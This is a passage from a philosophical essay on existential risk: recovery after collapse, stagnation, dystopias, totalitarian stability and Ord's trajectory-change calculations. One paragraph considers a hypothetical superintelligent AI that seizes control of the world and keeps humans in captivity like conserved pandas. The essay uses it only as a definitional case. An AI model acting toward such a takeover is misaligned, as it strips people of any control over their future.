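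Rodriguez is less worried. She points out that in 2018 a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice what Great Britain produced in 1850. Survivors could also burn charcoal and use wind and water power. Researchers who fitted a traditional windmill with a generator got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, while the average European uses about 40,000. But her figure for the mine is one year's output and does not show how much accessible coal would remain after another century of mining. She also doubts that the remaining resources would be enough for many successive recoveries.

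Rodriguez now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote the draft, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

The history of farming supports both her earlier optimism and her later concern. After the last glacial period ended around 11,700 years ago, people in several regions began farming independently within about 5,000 years of one another. This suggests that farming would soon return in a suitable climate. But *Homo sapiens* had already existed for about 200,000 years or more, and the leading explanation for the long delay is that the climate had been too cold or unstable. If a catastrophe ended the stable climate, this history would suggest another long delay. A nuclear winter is less worrying in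 this respect because Rodriguez expects survivors to need substitutes for ordinary farming for a decade at most.

Bostrom imagines a discovery that lets tiny groups cause enough destruction to bring down civilization. He thinks the atomic bomb could have been such a discovery if it had not required rare and expensive fissile material. Nobody could erase the knowledge, but it is hard to see how it would keep people poor forever. If using it requires laboratories or factories, survivors without them would be safe from it and could start to rebuild. The danger would return once they had rebuilt far enough, producing a cycle of collapses. The weapon could prevent recovery altogether only if it were simple enough to make in the ruins.

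### The historical evidence

The Black Death is the worst catastrophe that these writers cite. Undark's 2020 review of Ord's *The Precipice* says that it killed between a quarter and more than half of Europe's population, and possibly as much as 20% of the world's. A Happier World puts the global toll lower, at about a tenth, and adds that Europe's population recovered within two centuries and that its economic and technological development suffered little. The Undark review also reports Ord's view that even a severe pandemic would not end civilization.

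People have also rebuilt after much greater local destruction. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and destroyed or damaged 90% of its buildings. Within days a bank had reopened and a few trains were running, and the city regained its earlier population within a decade. But Rome, which declined in the fifth century, did not exceed its ancient peak population until the 1930s.

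These cases are weak evidence about a global collapse. As *The Future of Humanity* points out, every known collapse has been local, and other advanced societies carried on. The rest of Japan could send help to Hiroshima, but a global collapse would leave no unaffected country to help. We also have no case in which most of the world's people died, so extrapolating from a loss of 20% to a loss of 99% means relying on arguments about libraries and coal.

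Industrialization is especially hard to judge because it has started only once. Some economic historians think that Rome came close, as did Northern Song China (960–1127), which had blast furnaces, movable type and water-powered textile machines. If they are right, later societies would probably industrialize again fairly soon. Others think that Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez notes that a single start does not prove that the conditions were rare, because by the eighteenth century trade was already carrying ideas around the world and would have spread industry before a second society could invent it independently.

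### Rodriguez's odds of recovery

Rodriguez nevertheless tries to estimate how long industry would take to return, assuming that survivors would soon resume farming. If Britain industrialized about when we should have expected, the average wait is about 10,000 years. If Britain was lucky, and only one in ten repetitions of history would have produced industry so soon, the average is about 90,000 years.

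She then estimates how much faster the process would go with what the old civilization left behind:

| What would affect the speed of recovery | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources, and leftover tools and materials | 0.5× | 1.5× |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1× | 2× |
| Faster population growth | 1.1× | 3× |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5× | 10× |
| Aversion to technology | 0.9× | 1× |

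Multiplying each column gives a range of about 3 to 90 times the original speed. She therefore expects recovery to take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years on the pessimistic view.

Her last step is to compare these times with how long humanity would survive natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The figures fit a simple race. If recovery and extinction each have a constant chance of happening in any year, the chance that recovery comes first is

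average wait for extinction ÷ (average wait for extinction + average wait for recovery)

The survival of the genus *Homo* so far suggests a natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, if recovery took 300,000 years on average, about as long as our species needed the first time, the chance of recovering before a natural extinction would be 870,000 ÷ 1,170,000, or 74%. Her shorter recovery times raise this to between 97% and 99.99%, the range she gives in her summary.

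Those odds depend heavily on two of her choices. The first is to estimate extinction risk from a track record much longer than that of *Homo sapiens*. The record of *Homo sapiens* alone shows with near certainty only that the risk is below 1 in 14,000 a year. At that risk, the chance of recovery on her pessimistic timescale falls to between 32% and 93%. The second choice is the factor for institutions, which she calls very speculative. Without it, recovery would be between about 0.5 and 9 times as fast as the first time. The longest pessimistic wait would then be about 165,000 years, and the chance of recovering before extinction would be 84%, even with her lower extinction risk.

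The race also assumes that recovery will come if humanity waits long enough. When Rodriguez assumes that people survive until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, the chance of recovery is 100% on every timescale. Her figures therefore estimate how likely humanity is to survive the wait, and do not include the possibility of a permanent obstacle, such as a missing resource with no substitute. Someone who gave such an obstacle a 5% chance would have to reduce the 97% to about 92%.

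Haydn Belfield studied recovery from collapse in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*. In a comment on a script by A Happier World, he summarized his conclusion that unrecoverable collapse and extinction following a collapse are both unlikely, but that we can't rule them out. He thinks it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse for later progress than today's. The chance of recovery may also depend on such systems. Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* reports research in which a civilization's long-term prospects vary with how it governs itself and uses resources.

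### Recurrent collapse

Civilization could recover from one collapse and then collapse many more times. Bostrom thinks an endless cycle of collapse and recovery would need an unusual cause, strong enough to destroy global civilization every time but too weak to kill everyone. The cause would also have to return whenever people rebuilt to a certain level, whatever they had learned from earlier failures.

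The growing complexity of societies is one possible cause of collapse. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies add bureaucracy, infrastructure and armies to solve their problems until the returns no longer justify the cost. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* discusses whether technological and social complexity could make civilization fragile enough to create an existential risk. This cause could recur, because each new civilization would become complex as it advanced, but one of them might notice the problem and deal with it.

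Even a small chance of escape in each cycle makes a long series of collapses improbable. If that chance is 10%, the probability that the series continues through 50 cycles is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. For 100 cycles, it is about 0.003%. On average, the series would end in the tenth cycle.

This holds if the chance of a break from the pattern stays the same. *The Future of Humanity* notes that the pattern could continue forever if that chance fell towards zero fast enough. For example, if the chance were 10% in the first cycle and halved in each later one, the pattern would have about an 81% chance of never ending. It is hard to see why the chance would fall like this. Using up coal and metals would make it harder to break out upwards, but it would also make a final, unrecovered collapse more likely.

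The calculation implies that endless cycles are improbable, but not that a civilization caught in them will probably escape. The pattern can also end in extinction, so the 0.5% does not leave a 99.5% chance that civilization reaches maturity. If half of the 10% represented extinction and half a lasting recovery, about half of all such histories would end in each way. Bostrom still counts a very long series of collapses as permanent stagnation if humanity dies out before reaching maturity.

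Bostrom adds a more speculative doubt. If histories usually contained many cycles with similar populations, most people would live in the later ones. In a history of 50 such cycles, only one person in 50 would live in the first, as we do. He thinks this might suggest that civilizations tend to go extinct or transform themselves sooner than we would otherwise expect. The inference relies on treating ourselves as a random sample of everyone who ever lives, which philosophers dispute.

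### Plateaus

A permanent plateau also needs an explanation, and *The Future of Humanity* considers several. The laws of physics do not seem to rule out technologies far beyond ours. If people could divide the work into manageable steps, difficulty alone would only delay progress. Some technologies might be too complex to build by trial and error, but to cause a permanent plateau, this barrier would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and every other route to a radically different human condition.

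People might instead choose stagnation, but it would be permanent only if every country and underground movement kept to that choice for tens of thousands of years or more. Rodriguez raises a similar problem for the idea that survivors of a technological disaster might reject technology. Some groups probably would, but others would want its immediate benefits, and stopping them worldwide would itself require advanced weapons and surveillance.

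Such surveillance is why Bostrom takes plateaus somewhat more seriously than endless collapses. A stable world regime could deliberately prevent change, while each collapse in a cycle gives people another chance to do something different. But *The Future of Humanity* suggests that a regime with enough control over people's minds and behaviour to stop all progress might already have changed the human condition too much for its world to count as a plateau.

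### Stagnation that eventually ends

A stagnation lasting 33,000 years would be longer than recorded history but would take up only about 0.003% of the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable. Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years "brief" compared with the time in which a mature civilization could use the resources of space. If the delay were the only harm, there would be little reason to list temporary stagnation among irreversible losses.

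The larger expected loss comes from the chance that humanity dies out before it recovers. At the slow end of Rodriguez's main estimate, this chance is about 3%, so the expected loss from extinction is about a thousand times the loss from delay. Some of that risk would exist without a collapse, but an advanced civilization, unlike hunter-gatherers, could deflect an asteroid or store food for a volcanic winter.

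A plateau near today's level of technology could be much more dangerous than a return to hunting and gathering, because people without industry cannot build nuclear weapons or engineer a virus. If civilization stayed near its present level and faced the 0.1% annual risk of extinction that the Stern Review assumed, it would have only a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years, though it might learn to reduce that risk. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which can save fuel for a while by hovering but will crash unless it uses enough thrust to escape the Earth's gravity. Similarly, a pause in progress could keep humanity exposed to dangerous technologies without bringing it closer to the means of controlling them.

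Recovery would bring some of these dangers back. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an online essay, criticizes writers for rarely defining "recovery" and proposes that it should mean regaining enough technology for a civilization to be able to cause its own collapse again. Even a complete recovery, by that definition, leaves humanity short of maturity. A society that rebuilt after a nuclear war would eventually be able to make nuclear weapons again, and would have to avoid using them a second time.

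A temporary stagnation, however long, therefore does not belong on a list of irreversible outcomes in its own right. The catastrophe that causes it may still belong on a list of dangers to prevent, because it raises the risk of extinction and the stagnation might turn out to be permanent. Whether it belongs there depends on the list's threshold for loss. A 3% chance of extinction falls far short of the 50% or 90% loss of expected value that Greaves would require for an existential catastrophe, but it is thirty times the 0.1% threshold that MacAskill and Assadi set for a grand challenge.

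## Flawed realization and unrecoverable dystopia

Bostrom uses the term "flawed realization" for a future in which humanity survives every collapse and develops every feasible technology but still wastes its potential. Ord's category of unrecoverable dystopias includes most of the same cases. Such futures are harder to recognize than a collapse because doing so requires a judgment about value.

### "Dismally and irremediably flawed"

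Bostrom calls a flaw dismal if it lets humanity realize only a small part of the possible value, and irremediable if nobody could feasibly correct it later.

Suppose the best future is worth 100. A mature civilization spends its first thousand years under a cruel government, then overthrows it and goes on to realize 99. Another permanently loses a tenth of its resources through a badly drafted treaty and realizes 90. Neither case is a flawed realization, because people could remedy the cruelty, though it was terrible, and the permanent loss of resources is not dismal. A list of lasting changes would still include the treaty.

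A civilization's early years are a poor guide to whether it meets these conditions. Bostrom points out that it would start with one planet and perhaps part of its solar system. Because nothing travels faster than light, it would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. It might do best to save most of its energy until the universe is older and colder, when some computations would take less energy. A civilization could therefore be doing well even if it seemed idle for a million years, and one that looked impressive could be wasting resources its descendants will need. Bostrom thinks this matters even to someone who cares only about particular individuals, since minds that run on computers could live as long as their resources lasted.

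### Unconsummated and ephemeral realization

In an unconsummated realization, humanity never puts its mature technology to good use, as in Bostrom's example of a rich civilization of unconscious machines.

Bostrom's other examples are less extreme. The future might contain some conscious beings, but far fewer than a better use of resources would have allowed. It might contain a vast number of minds that are much less happy than they could have been. Or the minds might be very happy, but the future might lack some other ingredient of the greatest possible value. Bostrom does not name this ingredient, and people would disagree about what it is. For example, if every mind spent eternity in drugged bliss, someone who values only happiness might consider that future a success, while someone who values knowledge or achievement would consider it a failure.

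An ephemeral realization begins well and then decays because of how humanity reached maturity. Bostrom imagines a civilization that is already divided when it reaches maturity, splits into competing factions and can never reunite. That moment may have been its last and best chance to form a "singleton", his term for a world order with a single decision-making authority. Without one, the factions might fight, or economic competition among machine intelligences might favour undesirable kinds of mind. Colonists might also use up resources racing to claim more of space. Bostrom doubts that war would go on forever, since a treaty or conquest would probably end it, but he notes that the threat of war alone wastes resources on arms.

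Competition can ruin everyone even if no one wants it to. Suppose ten colonies share a resource. A colony that exploits it without restraint gains 3 units of wealth, but the damage reduces every colony's wealth by 1 unit, including its own. Each colony therefore comes out 2 units ahead by doing so, whatever the others do. If all ten do it, each gains 3 units and loses 10, leaving it 7 units worse off than if all had held back.

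### Ord's three kinds of dystopia

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes an unrecoverable dystopia as locked into "a terrible form, with little or no value". He divides these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one.

The colonies illustrate how an undesired dystopia could arise. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on dystopia gives a stranger example from the blogger Scott Alexander. His imaginary society has two rules: everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. Each person hates the system but obeys it because the others would kill a lone rebel. If everyone stopped on the same day, nobody would be punished.

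Alexander's society shows why a hated system can persist, but not that one could persist forever. A secret ballot or a trusted messenger might end it, and a technologically mature civilization should be good at inventing ways to coordinate. The competing colonies are more worrying because they could be light-years apart and unable to check whether the others were keeping an agreement.

In an enforced dystopia, a powerful group imposes the system on everyone else. The forum's entry cites George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the best-known fictional example and North Korea as arguably a real one on a local scale. The main question about such a dystopia is how the group could stay in power.

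The entry's example of a desired dystopia is Bostrom's civilization without consciousness, which people might create willingly by handing over more and more of their activities to AI systems or digital copies of themselves. If minds that run on computers cannot be conscious, experience would gradually disappear. Even if they can, it might disappear because unconscious minds did the same work more cheaply and outcompeted conscious ones. The inhabitants might still insist that they were conscious and that their lives were worth living. All this could happen without anyone noticing a disaster, which fits the point in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* that an existential catastrophe can be slow and need not look catastrophic.

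### What has ended totalitarian regimes

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) examined whether a totalitarian world order could be stable. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he first notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's Reich after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power there in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people in China resume fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets.

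Caplan asks whether past totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. If such regimes are bound to fail, he thinks totalitarianism probably does not count as a global catastrophic risk. But if future rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes, it would be one of the most important of these risks to prevent.

His answer is that a regime lasts only if each generation of leaders is as committed as the one before. But while free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to learn from them to avoid falling dangerously behind, and this exposes its future leaders to ideas that weaken their commitment. In an Econlib post (2010), Caplan argues that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation was not ruthless enough to keep it going, and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. In an earlier Econlib post (2009),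 he claims that Soviet communism could have lasted forever with strict internal security and nuclear weapons.

Two changes would remove the dilemma. The first is any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession, such as a treatment that keeps a dictator alive for centuries or a reliable test of possible heirs' loyalty. Bostrom suggests that a regime might make its overthrow impossible by combining constant surveillance with mind-control drugs. The second change is a totalitarian world government, which would have no free neighbours to corrupt its heirs and no foreign army to defeat it.

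The historical evidence for this theory is thin, because there have been only a few such regimes and nobody can test what Stalin would have done in 1985. North Korea provides mixed evidence. The ruling family has twice passed power from father to son while sharing a border with a rich democracy. It did this by shutting out foreign influence, but its economy fell far behind, a consequence of isolation that Caplan's theory predicts. A world government might also find some things harder than a single country does, since it would lose the foreign enemy that dictators use to justify hardship, and any split in its leadership could divide the world again.

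According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, to become stable, a totalitarian regime would first need to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

Caplan nevertheless gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, according to a passage he quotes in a post on Econlib (2008). A thousand years is only a millionth of the time the Earth may remain habitable. If a regime had an even chance of surviving its first thousand years and its yearly chance of falling stayed constant, it would have only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of falling would have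 to be about 1 in 1.4 million. Caplan's 5% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of unrecoverable dystopia. A regime that had solved the problem of succession might become safer with age, but that claim needs a separate argument, such as one involving AI systems that enforce the regime's rules.

Caplan's world government might not be a flawed realization in Bostrom's sense either. Competition with free countries forces a totalitarian state to keep its technology up to date. A world government would have no competitors, so its rulers could let technology stagnate, and the result would be permanent stagnation instead.

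Bostrom fears that humanity might decay because it never formed a single authority, while Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could persuade people to form one. Bostrom also recognizes this second danger, writing that global coordination strong enough to monitor everyone would create very significant existential risks, including repressive totalitarian rule. Someone who lists both dangers therefore cannot treat a world government simply as a safeguard.

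### A pleasant future with 5% of the possible value

Suppose humanity settles permanently into a pleasant way of life that realizes 5% of the value it could have had. Bostrom's definition seems to include this future, since 5% is a small part, although few people would call it dismal. Like a comfortable plateau, it fits Ord's wording awkwardly, because the loss of potential is great but nothing about the world is terrible.

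The answer also depends on what the 5% is a share of, because Greaves measures losses against expected value. If the best future is worth 100 and humanity could have expected 50, settling for 5 loses 90% of the expected value, which equals the higher threshold she considers. If humanity could have expected only 20, settling for 5 loses 75%, which exceeds her lower threshold of 50% but not the higher one.

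People with different moral views would disagree about whether a given world realizes 5% of the possible value. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free, with no wars and a restored natural world. If this continued for a billion years and people lived to a hundred, there would be 10<sup>18</sup> lives. Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10<sup>32</sup> lives of that length. Someone who values every happy life equally would conclude that the utopia realizes at most a hundred-trillionth of the possible value.

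MacAskill and Assadi think common sense would rate a common-sense utopia far above a hundred-trillionth of the possible value. They say no future seems good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But if extinction is worth zero, refusing the gamble implies only that the utopia is worth more than a thousandth of the better future. Someone could refuse and still think the utopia realizes just 1% of the possible value. The intuition therefore counts strongly against the hundred-trillionth figure but does not settle whether the utopia is a flawed realization.

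### A future that its inhabitants endorse

Ord's category of desired dystopias shows that he does not treat popularity as proof of success. Bostrom's definition does not mention what the inhabitants want, so a popular future can be dismal. It is harder to say whether such a future is irremediable. Suppose the inhabitants could transform their society by a simple vote but never will, because they see nothing wrong with it. If Bostrom's phrase "cannot feasibly" means that they lack the means to fix their society, this future is remediable. If it means that there is no realistic prospect of their doing so, the future is irremediable.

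Ord's best-policy measure of potential faces the same problem here as in the dictator cases, because the contented society could still adopt the best policy. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who avoids learning what is morally valuable in case this changes his preferences. A whole population could do the same.

It is also hard to say who is mistaken. Suppose everyone becomes convinced that creating extra happy people does not make the world better, and humanity lives contentedly on Earth until the sun makes it uninhabitable. Someone who thinks extra happy lives do add value would see an enormous loss that its victims had been persuaded to help bring about. The inhabitants would reply that nobody has lost anything. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions cannot settle this dispute, because applying either one requires already knowing how to measure value or potential.

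### Humanity as a conserved species

MacAskill and Assadi imagine a superintelligent AI that takes control of the world and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive, much as we conserve giant pandas. They call this an existential catastrophe. It is not an extinction, although the survivors would have no influence over the future.

Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, the survival of those people makes little difference, because the AI counts as "humanity" in his broad sense. If the AI reaches technological maturity and wastes the result, the future is a flawed realization even if a human reserve survives.

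Now suppose the AI fills the galaxy with happy and creative beings, while keeping *Homo sapiens* in comfortable captivity. Earth-originating intelligent life has realized much of its potential, so there is no catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. Ord's definition concerns humanity's potential, so the answer depends on whether the AI and its creations count as part of humanity. *Are existential risks just about humanity* uses the phrase "humanity or its 'descendants'" to exclude intelligent life that arises on Earth independently of us. An AI that people built did not arise independently, but it is not obvious that it would count as a descendant if it held humans captive.

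If the new beings do not count, humanity has lost its potential, but it is unclear which of Ord's three types applies. The captives are not extinct. They might live in small bands without civilization, which resembles an unrecoverable collapse, or keep their cities and universities but live under permanent guard, which resembles a dystopia.

### Futures worse than extinction

A future can be worse than one with no people in it. In the BBC article *The grim fate that could be 'worse than extinction'*, Minardi (2020) raises this possibility for permanent totalitarianism and asks how long the Nazis might have stayed in power if Germany had built the atomic bomb before the United States.

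Bostrom's and Ord's definitions include a future of endless torture but understate how bad it would be. Saying that such a future realizes only a small part of the possible value does not distinguish it from the pleasant future that realizes 5%, and "little or no value" is an odd description of a world whose value is far below zero. In a note, Bostrom mentions that his grid could have a further level of severity, "hellish", for conditions much worse than death, but he does not explore it. In another note, he says that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, in case it decides after long deliberation that a quick end would be better. He adds that this would be useful only to people wise enough not to use it by mistake. A tyrant would presumably not let his victims use it.

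Putting all existential catastrophes in one category can lead to bad choices. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction is worth zero and a permanent torture state is worth −300. One policy leaves a 2% risk of extinction, and another leaves a 1% risk of the torture state. Anyone who minimizes the chance of existential catastrophe will choose the second policy, even though its expected loss is twice as large (1% of 400, or 4, compared with 2% of 100, or 2).

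Vast suffering can also occur in a future that is not an existential catastrophe. Suppose humanity settles the accessible universe, 10<sup>32</sup> people live, and all but one in a thousand flourish. The remaining 10<sup>29</sup> would be miserable, far more people than have ever lived. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, an online essay, therefore treats catastrophes of astronomical suffering as a category that overlaps with existential catastrophes but is not a subset of them. Many unrecoverable dystopias would be both, but the future described here would be only a suffering catastrophe, so a list of existential catastrophes would omit it.

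### The objection from contested values

How bad these futures seem depends heavily on a person's view of creating new lives. *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* discusses an asymmetry principle, accepted by some people, that adding happy lives does not make an outcome better but adding miserable lives makes it worse. The essay points out that someone with this view would worry more about dystopias and suffering than about extinction. The table compares this view with one that adds up the happiness and suffering in all lives. The comparison covers only future lives, so it leaves out any harm to people alive now.

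| Permanent outcome | Adding up all happiness and suffering | The asymmetry principle |
|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | Nearly all value lost | Nothing lost |
| A rich civilization of unconscious machines | Nearly all value lost | Nothing lost |
| A happy population that never leaves Earth | Nearly all value lost | Nothing lost |
| A settled universe in which one life in a thousand is miserable | Close to the best future | Much worse than extinction |

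The two views lead to opposite verdicts on every row. Anyone who decides which of these outcomes counts as a dismal failure therefore takes a side in moral philosophy, and may then ask governments and donors to act on that choice. This strengthens the objection from Cremer and Kemp, who also ask how researchers can keep their own assumptions out of their risk analyses.

Bostrom accepts that existential risk is partly an evaluative concept and compares it to "democracy". People can disagree about whether a particular state is a democracy, but everyone can see that a jar of pebbles is not one. His own clear case, the small and miserable population in a wrecked ecosystem, is bad on almost any view. But that agreement does not extend to the pleasant future with 5% of the possible value or to the population that stays on Earth, which are the cases where the choice of definition matters. Even people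 who agree that a future is bad may disagree about whether preventing it is more urgent than preventing extinction.

Bostrom also replies that moral uncertainty is itself a reason for caution. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant effect. We may not know whether biodiversity is valuable in itself, but we are sure that losing it would not be good. We then have a reason to prevent the event, even though it might be harmless. Bostrom concludes that a list of existential risks can include outcomes that we reasonably think might be existentially bad.

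This works well when the possible mistake lies on one side only. If machines might lack consciousness, and nothing important would be lost by keeping some conscious beings in charge, caution clearly favours keeping them. But with settling the universe, either choice could be a mistake. On one view in the table, failing to do it would waste nearly everything, and on the other, doing it would create a moral disaster. Uncertainty gives us a reason to fear both outcomes, but to decide which to fear more, we would have to compare the stakes across rival moral theories. Bostrom says that exactly how to take fundamental moral uncertainty into account is an open question. His reply also makes the list longer, since almost any permanent future is terrible on some theory that a reasonable person might hold.

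Bostrom's last example is a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, he argues, we would still face an existential risk, because the future we chose might be dismally flawed in a way we had not noticed. The example is a good answer to the view that a worldwide vote would solve the problem of values. But it assumes that people can be wrong about what is good. Someone who believes that a good future is whatever people want would see no such risk, unless people might later regret their wish.

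The genie example also gives Cremer and Kemp some support. If all of humanity could choose badly, a small group of researchers could too, and they would be less likely to hear from someone who noticed the mistake. Bostrom's remedy is to keep options open until people understand more about what is valuable.

His replies therefore justify including some of these futures, but they do not make the list neutral. Limiting the list to extinction would make it easier to decide what belongs on it, but treating extinction as a grave loss also depends on a view that the asymmetry principle rejects. It would be more honest to record the moral assumptions behind each entry. Including a permanent regime that tortured its subjects would require hardly any, while including a happy population that never left Earth would require assuming that more happy people make the world better.

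## Persistent trajectory changes short of catastrophe

A treaty that permanently deprives a mature civilization of a tenth of its resources is a trajectory change in Beckstead's sense, even though it falls short of an existential catastrophe. Beckstead treats existential catastrophe as the extreme case of trajectory change.

Some later writers use "trajectory change" only for lasting changes other than existential catastrophes. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, for example, discusses moral change and value lock-in in a part called "Trajectory Changes", and extinction, collapse and stagnation in a separate part. Beckstead's phrase "smaller trajectory changes" refers unambiguously to only the less drastic cases.

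### Three kinds of benefit

Suppose a doctor cures a child's blindness. The child has a better life, his parents have more free time, and his school spends less on teaching him. Beckstead calls these fairly predictable, fairly short-run effects proximate benefits. The cure may also speed up development. The child might become a more productive worker and help other people do more, so the economy reaches each later stage slightly sooner. Beckstead calls consequences that spread this way ripple effects. Hospice care does predictable good now but arguably has much weaker ripple effects than better computers.

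A trajectory change alters the course of the world's development, not just its speed. Beckstead gives an example much smaller than an existential catastrophe. If a species of dolphin that people really loved died out, the world would be slightly worse from then on, even if its economy grew exactly as before.

Beckstead compares trajectory changes to what social scientists call path dependence. The QWERTY keyboard, for example, happened to suit typewriter makers. Another layout might be better, but switching would now be hard because many people have learned QWERTY and it helps if everyone uses the same layout. He is interested in effects that last much longer than a keyboard layout.

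He also draws on the idea of historical contingency. The light bulb was not contingent, because someone else would have invented it eventually. Thomas Edison mainly brought its benefits forward. The US Constitution was contingent, because the particular group of men who wrote it could easily have written something else. It is now hard to change. Beckstead thinks the rise of Christianity was also contingent, and that the particular morality it spread still influences the world.

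Beckstead thinks later generations could usually correct the mistakes we leave them, but he describes two kinds of exception. If values change, later people may not see the result as a problem. A standard may also become so entrenched that replacing it is not worthwhile.

Beckstead ranks trajectory changes above the other benefits because the future might be very long. He assumes at least a 1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance that it survives for 100 trillion. The expected future is then at least 10 billion years long, so reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 expected years of civilization. Making the present century go twice as well would add the value of only one more century, and he doubts that people could speed up progress by more than decades.

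These figures depend almost entirely on the 1-in-10,000 chance of a 100-trillion-year future. Without it, a 1% chance of a billion years gives an expected future of 10 million years. The same reduction in risk would then add only 10 years, a tenth of the benefit of making this century go twice as well.

### The value of a trajectory

Beckstead describes a trajectory as a set of graphs. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, Ord uses a single graph so that he can compare changes numerically. Its height, *v*(*t*), is the value humanity achieves per year at time *t*, with the present at time 0. For a utilitarian, this value is the happiness in the world minus the suffering. Someone else might include knowledge and art, or subtract something for inequality.

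If humanity lasts for another τ years, the total value of its future is the area under the curve:

*V* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>τ</sup> *v*(*t*) d*t* = *v̄*τ

where *v̄* is the average value per year. Ord gives distant years the same weight as near ones. He also assumes that we can add up value and assign each part of it to a date. This excludes some moral views, such as the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. On that view, we could not value one century without knowing how many people live in the others.

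Ord then distinguishes four simplified ways to change the curve:

- An advancement shifts the curve earlier, so that humanity reaches every later level sooner by a fixed amount of time.
- A speed-up makes humanity move along the curve faster by a fixed factor, so that its lead over the original schedule keeps growing.
- A gain adds a fixed amount of value to every year.
- An enhancement raises the value of every year by a fixed percentage.

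Beckstead's "speeding up development" could mean either of the first two.

To see what these changes are worth, suppose humanity lasts another million years and the value of each year rises linearly from 1 unit now to 19 at the end. The average is 10, so *V* is 10 million units.

An advancement of one year skips the coming year, which is worth 1 unit. If an outside event such as an asteroid impact fixes the date of humanity's end, humanity gets an extra year at its final level, worth 19 units, for a net benefit of 18. But if a technology that humanity invents will cause its end, faster progress may bring the end forward by a year too. Humanity then loses the coming year without gaining an extra one at its final level, a net loss of 1 unit.

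A speed-up of 0.1% takes humanity through its whole original history in about 999 fewer years. If the end date is fixed, humanity spends those 999 years at about its final level of 19 units a year instead of the average of 10, a gain of about 9,000 units. If the end also comes 999 years sooner, humanity loses 999 years of average value, or about 10,000 units.

The other two changes are a gain of 0.001 units a year, which adds up to 1,000 units over a million years, and an enhancement of 0.1%, which adds 0.1% of 10 million, or 10,000.

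### Why an enhancement resembles a reduction in extinction risk

Beckstead's calculations showed that reducing the risk of extinction and improving the future if humanity survives can have nearly the same effect on expected value. In Ord's framework, this is because both multiply the whole value of the future by some factor. If humanity faces a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe in the near future, raising its chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies expected value by 81/80, or 1.0125, which is the same effect as making every year 1.25% better.

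The table shows how the value of each change depends on the length and quality of the future. In the fourth column, humanity lasts 10 million years instead of 1 million. In the last column, it lasts 1 million years but the value of each year rises from 1 unit to 199, for an average of 100. Here δ*t* is the number of years advanced, δ*v* is the value gained per year, *v*<sub>0</sub> and *v*<sub>τ</sub> are the value per year now and at the end, and γ is a factor of 1.001. The results are rounded and leave out the near-term risk, which would reduce every row by the same proportion.

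| Change | Effect on *V* | Original example | Ten times as long | Ten times the average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year advancement, fixed end date | (*v*<sub>τ</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>)δ*t* | 18 | 18 | 198 |
| One-year advancement, earlier end | −*v*<sub>0</sub>δ*t* | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gain of 0.001 units a year | τδ*v* | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% speed-up, fixed end date | (*v*<sub>τ</sub> − *v̄*)(1 − 1/γ)τ | 9,000 | 90,000 | 99,000 |
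| 0.1% speed-up, earlier end | −*v̄*(1 − 1/γ)τ | −10,000 | −100,000 | −100,000 |
| 0.1% enhancement | (γ − 1)*v̄*τ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of survival multiplied by 1.001 | (γ − 1)*v̄*τ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

An advancement has the same value however long humanity lasts, because it exchanges one year at the start for one year at the end. The value of a gain grows with the length of the future but not with its quality. The value of speed-ups, enhancements and reductions in extinction risk grows with both.

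This makes it hard for an advancement to compete with a reduction in risk. In the example, advancing all progress by a year is worth as much as improving the chance of survival by about two parts in a million. Ord thinks such a small improvement in survival is much more achievable, because advancing all progress by a year might take an effort comparable to everyone alive working for a year.

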